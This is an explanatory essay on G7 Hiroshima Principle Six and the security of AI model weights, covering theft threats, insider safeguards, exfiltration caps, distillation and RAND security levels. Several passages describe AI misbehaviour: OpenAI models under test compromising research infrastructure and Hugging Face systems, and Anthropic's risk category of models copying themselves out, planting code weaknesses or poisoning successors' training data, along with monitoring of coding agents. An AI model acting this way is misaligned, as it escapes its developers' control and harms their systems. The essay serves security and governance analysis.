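# Hiroshima Guiding Principle Six: Security Controls for Advanced AI Systems and Model Weights

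## What principle six says and where its wording came from

Under the sixth Hiroshima Guiding Principle, organizations that develop advanced AI should protect their systems with physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. G7 leaders welcomed the eleven voluntary principles on 30 October 2023, along with a longer Code of Conduct. The Code's eleven actions follow the order of the principles, and the sixth action explains principle six in more detail.

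Both texts came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in May 2023 under Japan's presidency in response to the rapid spread of advanced AI (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). Digital ministers listed ten provisional principles on 7 September. On 13 October the European Commission opened a survey on a draft of eleven principles (G7, 2023, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*), and the G7 leaders issued the finished texts on 30 October. In December the ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI.

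The process is still running. By August 2026, its Friends Group of supporting governments had 69 countries and the European Union as members, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. G7 ministers built on the process that October when they discussed the security of the most capable models.

Neither text is law. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* offers "voluntary guidance", and the G7 leaders' statement of 30 October 2023 only calls on developers to commit to it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa class the Code as soft law. No one can enforce it in court, but companies can refer to it in a contract, judges may take it into account when deciding liability, and legislators can borrow from it. Japan has already worked the principles into its AI Guidelines for Business. The G7 presented both texts as guidance to follow "while governments develop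 more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

### What model weights are, and why a copy is worth stealing

Much of the argument about principle six concerns model weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are numbers in that chain. SiliconANGLE (2023) described them as components that help determine how the network processes data. A computer sets them during training by comparing the model's output with the output its developers want, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this over an enormous body of data. The result is a set of files. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, the files take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

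Weights cost far more to produce than to copy. A thief who gets them, along with the comparatively short code needed to run them, avoids the cost of training. He can run the model on his own machines, where the developer cannot see what he does with it or cut him off. He can also train it further, including to remove the refusals its developer built in. The developer has no way to recall the copy. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (September 2023) calls weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Some developers deliberately publish the weights of their models, known as open-weight models, and theft of those weights matters only until they are released.

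### The principle, clause by clause

Principle six of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* consists of two sentences, a request and a set of examples. In the first, the G7 asks organizations to "invest in and implement" security controls, so funding alone is not enough. The controls should be "robust", a word the G7 does not define. They should cover physical security (who can enter the data center), cybersecurity, and the insider threat, meaning the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or alters what they can reach. The controls should apply "across the AI lifecycle", which in the preamble covers design, development, deployment and use.

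The G7 then gives examples of these controls, which "may include" securing model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. Algorithms here are the methods and code a developer uses to train and run a model, and a thief can take them without taking the weights. The G7 mentions two means of securing these assets: operational security, roughly the working habits that keep sensitive information from leaking, and "appropriate cyber/physical access controls", which limit who can log in and who can enter the premises.

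"May include" is weak language. Read literally, the two sentences would let a developer secure its servers, leave the weights out of its security plan and still claim to follow principle six, though the drafters can hardly have wanted that.

The G7 asks organizations to follow all eleven principles "commensurate to the risks". The G7 digital ministers explained in their statement of 1 December 2023 that this depends on "the risk of the AI system and the role of the AI actor". Role is easier to judge than risk. A company that rents a model over the internet never holds the weights and cannot guard them, and the ministers accepted that only developers can apply some elements. A laboratory whose model could help someone build a weapon should plainly spend more on security than one whose model sorts invoices, but the G7 does not say how much protection a given level of risk requires, so each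 organization estimates both for itself.

### What the Code of Conduct adds

Action six of the Code repeats principle six almost word for word and then continues for two more paragraphs. The additions begin with an assessment of cybersecurity risks, followed by policies and "adequate technical and institutional solutions" to match those risks. This gives "appropriate" at least some content, because a developer's board or an auditor can compare its defenses with the attacks it has written down as expected.

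Under the principle, developers should also require their staff to store and handle model weights in "an appropriately secure environment with limited access". The G7 intends this to guard against unsanctioned release and unauthorized access. A release is unsanctioned if the weights leave the organization without its approval. Unauthorized access is broader, because it covers anyone who reaches or uses the weights without permission, even if they don't copy them. For example, it includes an intruder who runs an unreleased model inside the developer's own data center without taking any files.

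The Code also asks for vulnerability management, which in practice means routinely finding, ranking and fixing weaknesses. Organizations should review their security measures regularly so that these stay at "a high standard" and still suit the risks. Access limits keep most employees away from the weights, and the Code asks for an insider threat detection program to detect when someone who does have access starts to misuse it. The G7 sets the level of this program by the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, which is a sensible benchmark for a firm with good habits but a low one for a firm that guards its secrets badly.

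The word "should" occurs only once in action six of the Code, in the sentence on storing and handling weights. Weights are therefore an example in the principle but the subject of an express recommendation in the Code, while algorithms, servers and datasets stay under "may include" in both. The difference is modest, because "should" in a voluntary text is still advice, and a company that ignores it breaks at most its own commitment, if it made one.

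That same sentence covers the weights of advanced AI systems in general, with no exception for those already published. The word "unsanctioned" suggests that the recommendation applies only until a developer decides to publish, since that decision sanctions the release. Otherwise, the maker of an open-weight model would have to restrict access to a file that anyone can download.

### From the White House to the G7

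Most of the language on weights is older than the Hiroshima texts. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The third was to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Its phrases and those of action six match closely:

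| Subject | White House, July 2023 | G7 Code of Conduct, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" | "physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" |
| Storage | "storing and working with the weights in an appropriately secure environment" | "storing and working with the model weights"; "an appropriately secure environment with limited access" |
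| Danger | "the risk of unsanctioned release" | "the risk of unsanctioned release and the risk of unauthorized access" |
| Insiders | "a robust insider threat detection program" | "a robust insider threat detection program" |
| Benchmark | "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets" | "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets" |
| Access | "to those whose job function requires it" | "limiting access to proprietary and unreleased model weights" |

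Phrases this specific do not recur by accident, and the diplomacy of that summer also suggests that the G7 drew on the American commitments. In July, the White House announced that it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". It had consulted twenty governments on the commitments, including all six of its G7 partners, and wanted the result to "support and complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process. These details come from the July fact sheet, which the AGORA database of AI policy documents reproduces as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The ten provisional principles that G7 ministers listed in September included a recognizable counterpart to each of the eight American commitments.

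The G7 broadened the American text on weights by adding physical security, unauthorized access, the risk assessment, vulnerability management and regular review. The July commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, whereas the Code addresses "the most advanced AI systems" without fixing a date or a threshold. But the Code refers only to "limiting access" and omits the rule that only people whose job requires it may reach the weights, which was the easiest part of the American text to check. The American text was also firmer in tone. Named companies declared that they "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property, and they meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

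The G7 digital ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 has a single line on security, which asks developers to invest in "robust security controls, including cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". It mentions neither weights nor physical security. The October consultation draft restored weights as an example, added physical security and the AI lifecycle, and asked developers to "implement" controls as well as "invest in" them.

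The main sentence of that draft is unchanged in the final principle, and only the examples differ. The draft does not mention datasets. It also lacks the words "such as through", so it lists operational security measures alongside weights and servers, as if the measures themselves needed securing. The final version adds datasets and separates the things to protect from the means of protecting them. Both versions include the phrase "cyber/physical access controls".

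Other principles lost more between the draft and the final text. The seventh, on marking AI-generated content, gained the qualifier "where technically feasible", and the eleventh lost the word "audits". The stakeholder survey informed the final principles, according to the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, but principle six was not softened in this way. Perhaps everyone agreed that security matters, and it may also have helped that the wording contained no measurable commitments.

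### What the wording leaves open

Neither text specifies which attackers the controls should stop. A teenager with a stolen password, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service call for defenses that differ greatly in kind and cost, and "robust" could describe any of them. Neither text sets a measurable level of protection, such as the five security levels that the research organization RAND later proposed. The G7 set no date for the first risk assessment, no interval for the "regular" reviews and no penalty. It appointed no inspector and promised only to develop proposals for monitoring. Those proposals led to the OECD's voluntary reporting framework, whose 2026 version is still based on the Code's eleven actions (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*).

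There are arguments for this loose wording. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and can bridge different legal systems. A detailed technical rule from 2023 might also have become outdated. Habuka and Socol de la Osa nonetheless conclude that the Code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they suggest building on established information security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both existed in 2023, so the G7 could have referred to them without writing new standards.

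The American commitments give some idea of how companies act on such wording. Eight more companies accepted the same text on weights in September 2023, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that the sixteen signatories had done what they promised. The commitments contained no criteria for judging this, so the researchers first broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three concerned weights: cybersecurity practices, an insider threat detection program, and access only for relevant personnel. The companies averaged 53% across all commitments but only 17% on weight security, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

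The researchers counted only what companies had published, so the eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. The companies had never promised to publish their security practices and may have had good reasons not to, and some of them barely develop models. But seventeen months after the first companies signed, outsiders still could not tell whether most signatories were keeping their promise to protect model weights, whose wording the G7 had since adopted.

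## What has to be protected, from whom, and by which controls

The G7 lists model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets as examples of what developers should secure under principle six. Thieves want them for different reasons, and a control that protects one may do little to protect another.

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model where its developer can no longer monitor it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, focused on weight theft in a May 2025 report on its security measures. The company was mainly worried that a stolen model could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon over a long series of exchanges.

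Algorithms are more useful to a rival than to a criminal, because using a stolen training method requires chips, data and engineers. A company that has these can use the method on one model after another, whereas a stolen model goes out of date. The code for a training method may also be small enough to email, and an engineer who changes jobs will remember much of what matters.

An intruder who controls a server can use its computing power, read whatever it is processing, including model weights, and look for a way into neighboring machines. Datasets are expensive to collect and clean, so a competitor would save money by stealing them. Some also contain personal information.

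An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything. One way is unauthorized use, which means running the model in place without permission. The developer can stop this by cutting off the attacker's access, but can't regain control of a stolen copy. Another way is tampering, which means altering the weights, code or data. For example, an attacker might add text to a training set so that the finished model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase. Nothing goes missing, so the developer may release the altered model without noticing.

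The sentence on weights in the Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct concerns theft and unauthorized use. The word "tampering" appears in neither principle six nor action six, so developers have to infer that tampering is covered from the principle's phrase "information security", which specialists normally take to include keeping data unaltered.

### The three families of control

The G7 asks for physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards but says little about how they work. Anthropic's publications provide much of that detail. Its 2025 report covers a selection from "more than 100 new controls", and its *Risk Report* (February 2026) highlights ten that protect weights. The company designed them mainly to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and left the most capable state hackers out of scope. The G7 also asks developers to "invest" in security.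 In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related jobs, at the low end of the 5 to 10% it had planned.

**Physical security** keeps attackers away from the hardware. Someone with physical access to a server can remove its drives or attach a device that records the data passing through it. Data centers therefore use fences, guards, badge readers and locked cages, and they destroy old drives. Anthropic describes layered security at its offices, procedures for guests and secure destruction of storage media. It also counts coercing an employee as a physical attack.

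Anthropic also offers its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so part of this work falls to the companies that own the data centers. Anthropic requires these partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples include multi-factor login, audit logs and penetration tests (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses), but not guards or locks. Large cloud companies presumably have guards and locks anyway, but a developer that rents computers has to rely on their owner for much of the physical security that principle six calls for.

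Cybersecurity works as a series of obstacles. Suppose a hacker sets up a fake login page to steal an Anthropic engineer's credentials. The engineer logs in with a hardware key, a small device that works only with the genuine site, so the fake page collects nothing usable. If the hacker tries malicious software instead, the engineer's laptop will not run any program the company has not approved in advance. If he steals a valid login token, sensitive systems reject it when the request comes from outside approved network locations, and privileged accounts have to log in again every hour. Barriers between parts of the network make it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one.

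An employee who needs access to the weights themselves has to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. One stolen account or one dishonest employee is therefore less likely to expose the weights. The weak point is the second person, who may approve requests without checking them. Anthropic has seen a similar problem among employees who review a coding agent's commands. It thinks they have become less careful because almost all of the commands are harmless.

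Encryption makes files unreadable without a key, which protects the weights if someone steals a drive or intercepts a transfer. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so encryption offers much less protection against an intruder who already controls that server.

It is hard to know how completely Anthropic applies these measures. In 2025 the company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company listed the same ten controls in its next risk report but redacted caveats on six of them.

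**Insider safeguards** deal with people who are already past many of these obstacles. Need-to-know access gives each employee only what the job requires, so fewer people can do damage. Monitoring helps detect misuse by those who still can. Anthropic collects security logs in one place, runs automated checks for unusual activity and plants decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. Someone then has to investigate any alert to find out, for example, whether an engineer who opened an odd file at 3 a.m. was stealing it or fixing a fault, and suspend the engineer's access if necessary.

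Anthropic claims protection only against "unsophisticated insiders". It classes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access, as a sophisticated insider and so out of scope. These are the people an insider program most needs to watch. The G7 asks for a program that detects such people, which is less demanding than stopping them.

### How a cap on outgoing data buys time

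Most of these measures are common practice at careful companies. One that Anthropic considers more experimental is a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic explained that the cap helps protect the weights because they are so large that copying them out at a limited speed would take a long time.

The time a thief needs to copy a model's weights is the file size divided by the transfer speed. A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. A security team could miss a 28-hour leak over a weekend, but it would have months to notice and block a 116-day one. Anthropic describes its own weights as "multi-terabyte", so copying them would take proportionally longer.

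| Cap | 10 megabytes of code | 1 terabyte of weights | 3 terabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 1 second | 28 hours | 3.5 days |
| 2 megabytes a second | 5 seconds | 5.8 days | 17 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 100 seconds | 116 days | 347 days |

A cap does almost nothing to protect algorithms, because even the slowest connection in the table can carry the code out in under two minutes. A company also can't set the cap as low as it likes on machines that serve customers, because the answers have to get out. If 10,000 people each receive 200 characters a second, the answers take up 2 megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would have the terabyte of weights in less than six days. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would halve that time, with some loss of quality.

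A cap on outbound data rates does not stop someone from leaving with a drive or from using or altering the model in place, and an insider with the right permissions could simply raise the limit. The cap also depends on monitoring, because a thief who goes unnoticed can still eventually copy all the weights. Anthropic called its caps "preliminary" in 2025, and it thinks it may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

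### Open-weight releases

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the same access that a thief would gain by stealing them. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that users could probably remove the safeguards from released weights through further training, so such a model might never pass the company's tests against misuse.

Principle six still allows the release, because a release the developer chose is not "unsanctioned". Principle one covers whether publishing is wise, because it calls for developers to identify and reduce risks before deployment.

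Principle six still applies to developers of open-weight models. The weights are unreleased until publication, so a leak a week early is unsanctioned. The training code, datasets and servers often stay private afterwards. Tampering may even matter more for an open-weight model, because thousands of people could download an altered file before anyone noticed, and the developer could not recall it.

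### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company sends a model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This copies some of the original model's abilities without access to its weights.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The NSA (2026) announced the warning on 8 September. The agencies say the firms had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers and using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional blocks. The agencies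 accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique", but object to the scale, the evasion and the broken terms of use.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The agencies also have at least one date wrong or badly worded. They include Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until September 2025.

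Principle six covers distillation only in part. No weights leave the developer, so there is no unsanctioned release. The agencies accuse the firms of "unauthorized access", a phrase that also appears in action six. But action six uses it in a sentence about storing and handling weights in a secure environment, which does not stop a customer who pays for answers under a false name. The general word "cybersecurity" can cover false accounts and evaded blocks, but it cannot reasonably cover a firm that opens an account honestly and keeps to the terms. Principle two, which asks developers to watch for patterns of misuse after deployment, fits distillation better.

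The defenses also differ from those for weights. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers those accounts receive and sharing information between companies. Anthropic shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original, and for Claude Fable 5 it also has a smaller model paraphrase much of the text written between steps of a task. To test this, it trained other models on the resulting transcripts. They gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defenses "not yet highly robust". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic also restricted users' ability to edit the conversation history.

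Better defenses against distillation could make weight security more important. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as other ways of extracting a model's abilities become harder.

Developers can also release a distilled model with open weights. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) notes that, according to the agencies, Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights are open. If they are right, anyone can download a model trained partly on data from Claude, even though Anthropic never lost Claude's weights.

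### The Mythos Preview contractors

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organizations. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The contractors used models outside their assigned work and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights or customer data.

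That same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) described a group that had reportedly accessed Mythos using the credentials of a contractor's employee. It is unclear whether this was the same incident.

Principle six covers what the contractors did if "unauthorized access" includes using a model without taking its weights. The G7 named unauthorized access as a separate risk from unsanctioned release, and the phrase would add little if it applied only to people who take the files. A strict reader could still object that the contractors reached only an interface. But they had no permission to use Mythos Preview at all, unlike many of the accused distillers, who had paid for accounts and broke the terms.

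The case also involved an insider threat, since the contractors misused their legitimate access to part of Anthropic's systems. Action six includes a program for detecting such threats. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but it learned of the misuse from an outsider, so its detection fell short of the Code. A cap on outgoing data would not have helped, because the contractors needed only the model's answers.

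### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code. Developers now let agents work inside their own systems, sometimes with nearly the same access as an engineer. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) cites the incident as a reason for regulation.

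Anthropic treats sabotage by its own models as a separate risk category. The possibilities it examined in February 2026 included a model copying itself outside the company, planting hidden weaknesses in code, or poisoning the training data of its successors. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" then, and raised the rating to "low" in August.

Principle six covers AI agents if the term "insider threat" includes them. The G7 did not limit the term to people, and an agent meets the usual definition because it has legitimate access and can misuse it. The drafters probably had employees in mind, though. Action one of the Code mentions models that copy themselves as a danger to test for, but action six does not mention this danger.

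Some safeguards against insiders are easy to apply to AI agents. A company can restrict what an agent may access, log what it does and require a person to approve sensitive steps. Background checks and the threat of dismissal do not work on agents, so companies depend more on monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic was using a second model to check at least a tenth of its coding agent's code edits and commands, for more than 90% of employees. These checks raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models filtered and summarized the alerts, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

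## How much security is enough against criminals and against states

The G7 did not define "robust" or "appropriate". The one standard it gave is the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, and this applies only to the insider threat program. That standard suits model weights less well than it suits a secret recipe. A company bears most of the loss if its recipe is stolen, so it has good reason to guard it, but a thief could use model weights to harm people who have no stake in the company. The comparison also doesn't indicate whether the defenses would work, because a company can guard its secrets carefully by industry standards and still be helpless against a foreign intelligence service.

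Alternatively, a developer can start by naming the attacker it wants to stop. It might decide that a criminal gang must not be able to steal its weights, list what such a gang can do, and build its defenses to match. It can then test those defenses by hiring people to attempt the theft.

### A scale based on the attacker

RAND (2024) took this approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels that are still in use. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, mostly from AI companies, the security industry and government. General frameworks such as NIST's let each organization set its own requirements. RAND thinks that is reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but a problem when its security affects everyone else.

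The scale is based on five classes of attack, OC1 to OC5 (OC means operational capacity). Each class includes the abilities of the ones below it. RAND classifies the operation and not just the attacker, so a skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random and as OC3 when it puts real effort into one target. An intelligence agency's standard operations are OC4, and the few that a leading state treats as a top priority are OC5.

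RAND then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are routine, such as cracking passwords or attacking outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, breaking in with weapons and seizing the building with military force. Sophisticated attacks can be cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give its owner full remote control of a device. The experts estimated how likely each class of operation was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

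Each security level corresponds to one class of attack. RAND generally placed each defense at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly use the method it guards against.

| Level | Whom the system can probably stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's data center security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, hardware login keys, outside security reviews |
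| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
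| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

Even SL2 is harder to meet than it looks. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. SL2 also doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

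Up to SL3, a company can rely largely on careful use of existing technology. At SL4, it can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. For example, an insider with the right permissions can raise a software cap on outgoing data, but not one built into the hardware. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which addresses the main weakness of ordinary encryption by using special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

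The experts agreed much less about how to defend against the most capable attackers. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about caps on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to normal work. A company that implements every SL4 measure has therefore not shown that it can stop an intelligence agency. RAND itself describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

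For SL5, RAND claims only that a system "could plausibly" stop such attacks, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. Attaching a probability to the goal would make it more precise. Suppose a state's best effort to steal the weights has a 90% chance of failing over two years. If the odds stay the same in each two-year period, the chance that the weights stay secure for ten years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. Such a system would hardly be "state-proof", but those odds may be acceptable because weights go out of date quickly.

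The scale is also narrower than principle six. RAND looked only at the theft or copying of weights and left out tampering, so a developer could reach a high level and still have poorly protected training data.

RAND has since extended the scale to algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways to steal them and five matching levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A short conversation may be enough to give away a useful insight, so the main defense is compartmentalization, which limits how many people or systems hold the complete idea. The lower levels mostly extend ordinary business practice. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Principle six names both weights and algorithms, but protecting algorithms from a state would disrupt research far more than protecting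 weights would.

Other researchers are trying to turn the top security level into a standard that a data center could build to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version, meant to preserve productivity and allow for updates.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it.

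Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the exact rating. Outside reviewers can miss both good defenses and weaknesses, so the true level could be higher or lower.

The broader finding doesn't depend on those reviews. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 still leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who chain together several zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company says that no frontier developer, including itself, can stop these groups. Anthropic presumably knows less about its rivals' defenses than about its own, but it has no obvious reason to understate its own.

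Anthropic's public statements are also consistent with a rating just below SL3, RAND's third security level. SL3 covers insiders such as disgruntled employees, while in 2025 Anthropic claimed protection only against unsophisticated insiders. That claim would not cover an engineer with a grudge and regular access to the weights, as SL3 would.

Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more targets. It also thinks AI capabilities are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers.

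Both companies are preparing for spies as well as hackers. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing another Financial Times article, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former head of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

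These steps make sense, since RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a major source of risk. But they don't show which security level a company has reached, because former intelligence officers can improve vetting and investigations fairly quickly, while SL4 may require changes to how companies set up their data centers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which cover safeguards against misuse as well as security. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and promised to protect the weights from corporate spies, among others. A critic later argued that the company was probably breaking this promise.

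The critic doubted that Anthropic could prevent corporate espionage if a team at one of the cloud companies that run its models set out to steal the weights. Some people who work for the data center owners can access the machines, and those owners may have commercial interests that conflict with Anthropic's.

Someone at Anthropic replied that people with this kind of access count as sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 excludes, even if they work for another company. The critic answered that this left out hundreds of people with opportunity and motive, and that nobody reading the policy would guess this.

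Anthropic's definition supports the reply, because it depends on access to systems that process weights and doesn't mention who employs the person. But the policy also treated suppliers separately from the workforce, and it required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's data center would meet the standard. A reader could reasonably conclude that the partner's staff were covered. The critic was right that the policy was unclear, but that doesn't prove a breach. The ambiguity makes little practical difference, since on either reading Anthropic did not claim to be able to stop these people. The case also shows that standards based on types of attacker mean little unless it is clear who belongs to each group.

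Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate AI research. The company says it cannot commit to that level of security unilaterally.

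For automated research, it also recommends that companies prevent serious misuse by their most privileged insiders, including the chief executive. The blogger thezvi welcomed this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and took it to mean that security must now cover insider threats. That reading is generous, at least for the July version, which includes this only in its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people and models.

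Anthropic also writes that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This bears on the data center dispute because companies could then stop counting a cloud partner that followed the rules as a potential attacker.

### The national security argument

The case for going beyond SL3 rests on three premises. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Foreign states will try to steal them. And a company will pay for security only up to its own expected loss, which is smaller than society's. If these premises are true, companies will protect their weights too little unless someone else pays for more security or requires it.

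In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5 because AI is becoming part of the American economy, defense and critical infrastructure. He also warns that AI will make less well-funded attackers more dangerous. If he is right, defenses that stop criminals today may not stop them for long.

**Stolen weights run without safeguards.** To use them, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture (its basic structure), which RAND thinks he might be able to infer from the weights. But a state may be able to get similar abilities without theft, through distillation or by downloading a rival open-weight model. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its models since February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes GLM 5.3, which is freely available, as equal in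 capability to Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is right, a state would gain little by stealing Mythos 5.

That is one blogger's opinion, however, and the objection is weaker for models that nobody outside the company can use. Outsiders can't distill a model without seeing its outputs, and a developer's newest model may have no open-weight equivalent. The argument for strong security is therefore strongest for the most advanced models and weakens as others catch up. RAND similarly excludes models whose weights are not critical to protect.

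States will try to steal model weights, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. RAND cites reports that US agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, as well as severe breaches at Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies. Anthropic told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. But RAND gives two examples of leaked leading models, from Meta and Mistral, and attributes neither to a state.

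The lack of a known theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often states target AI companies. Still, governments that spy on technology companies probably spy on AI companies too, because AI is currently the most valuable technology.

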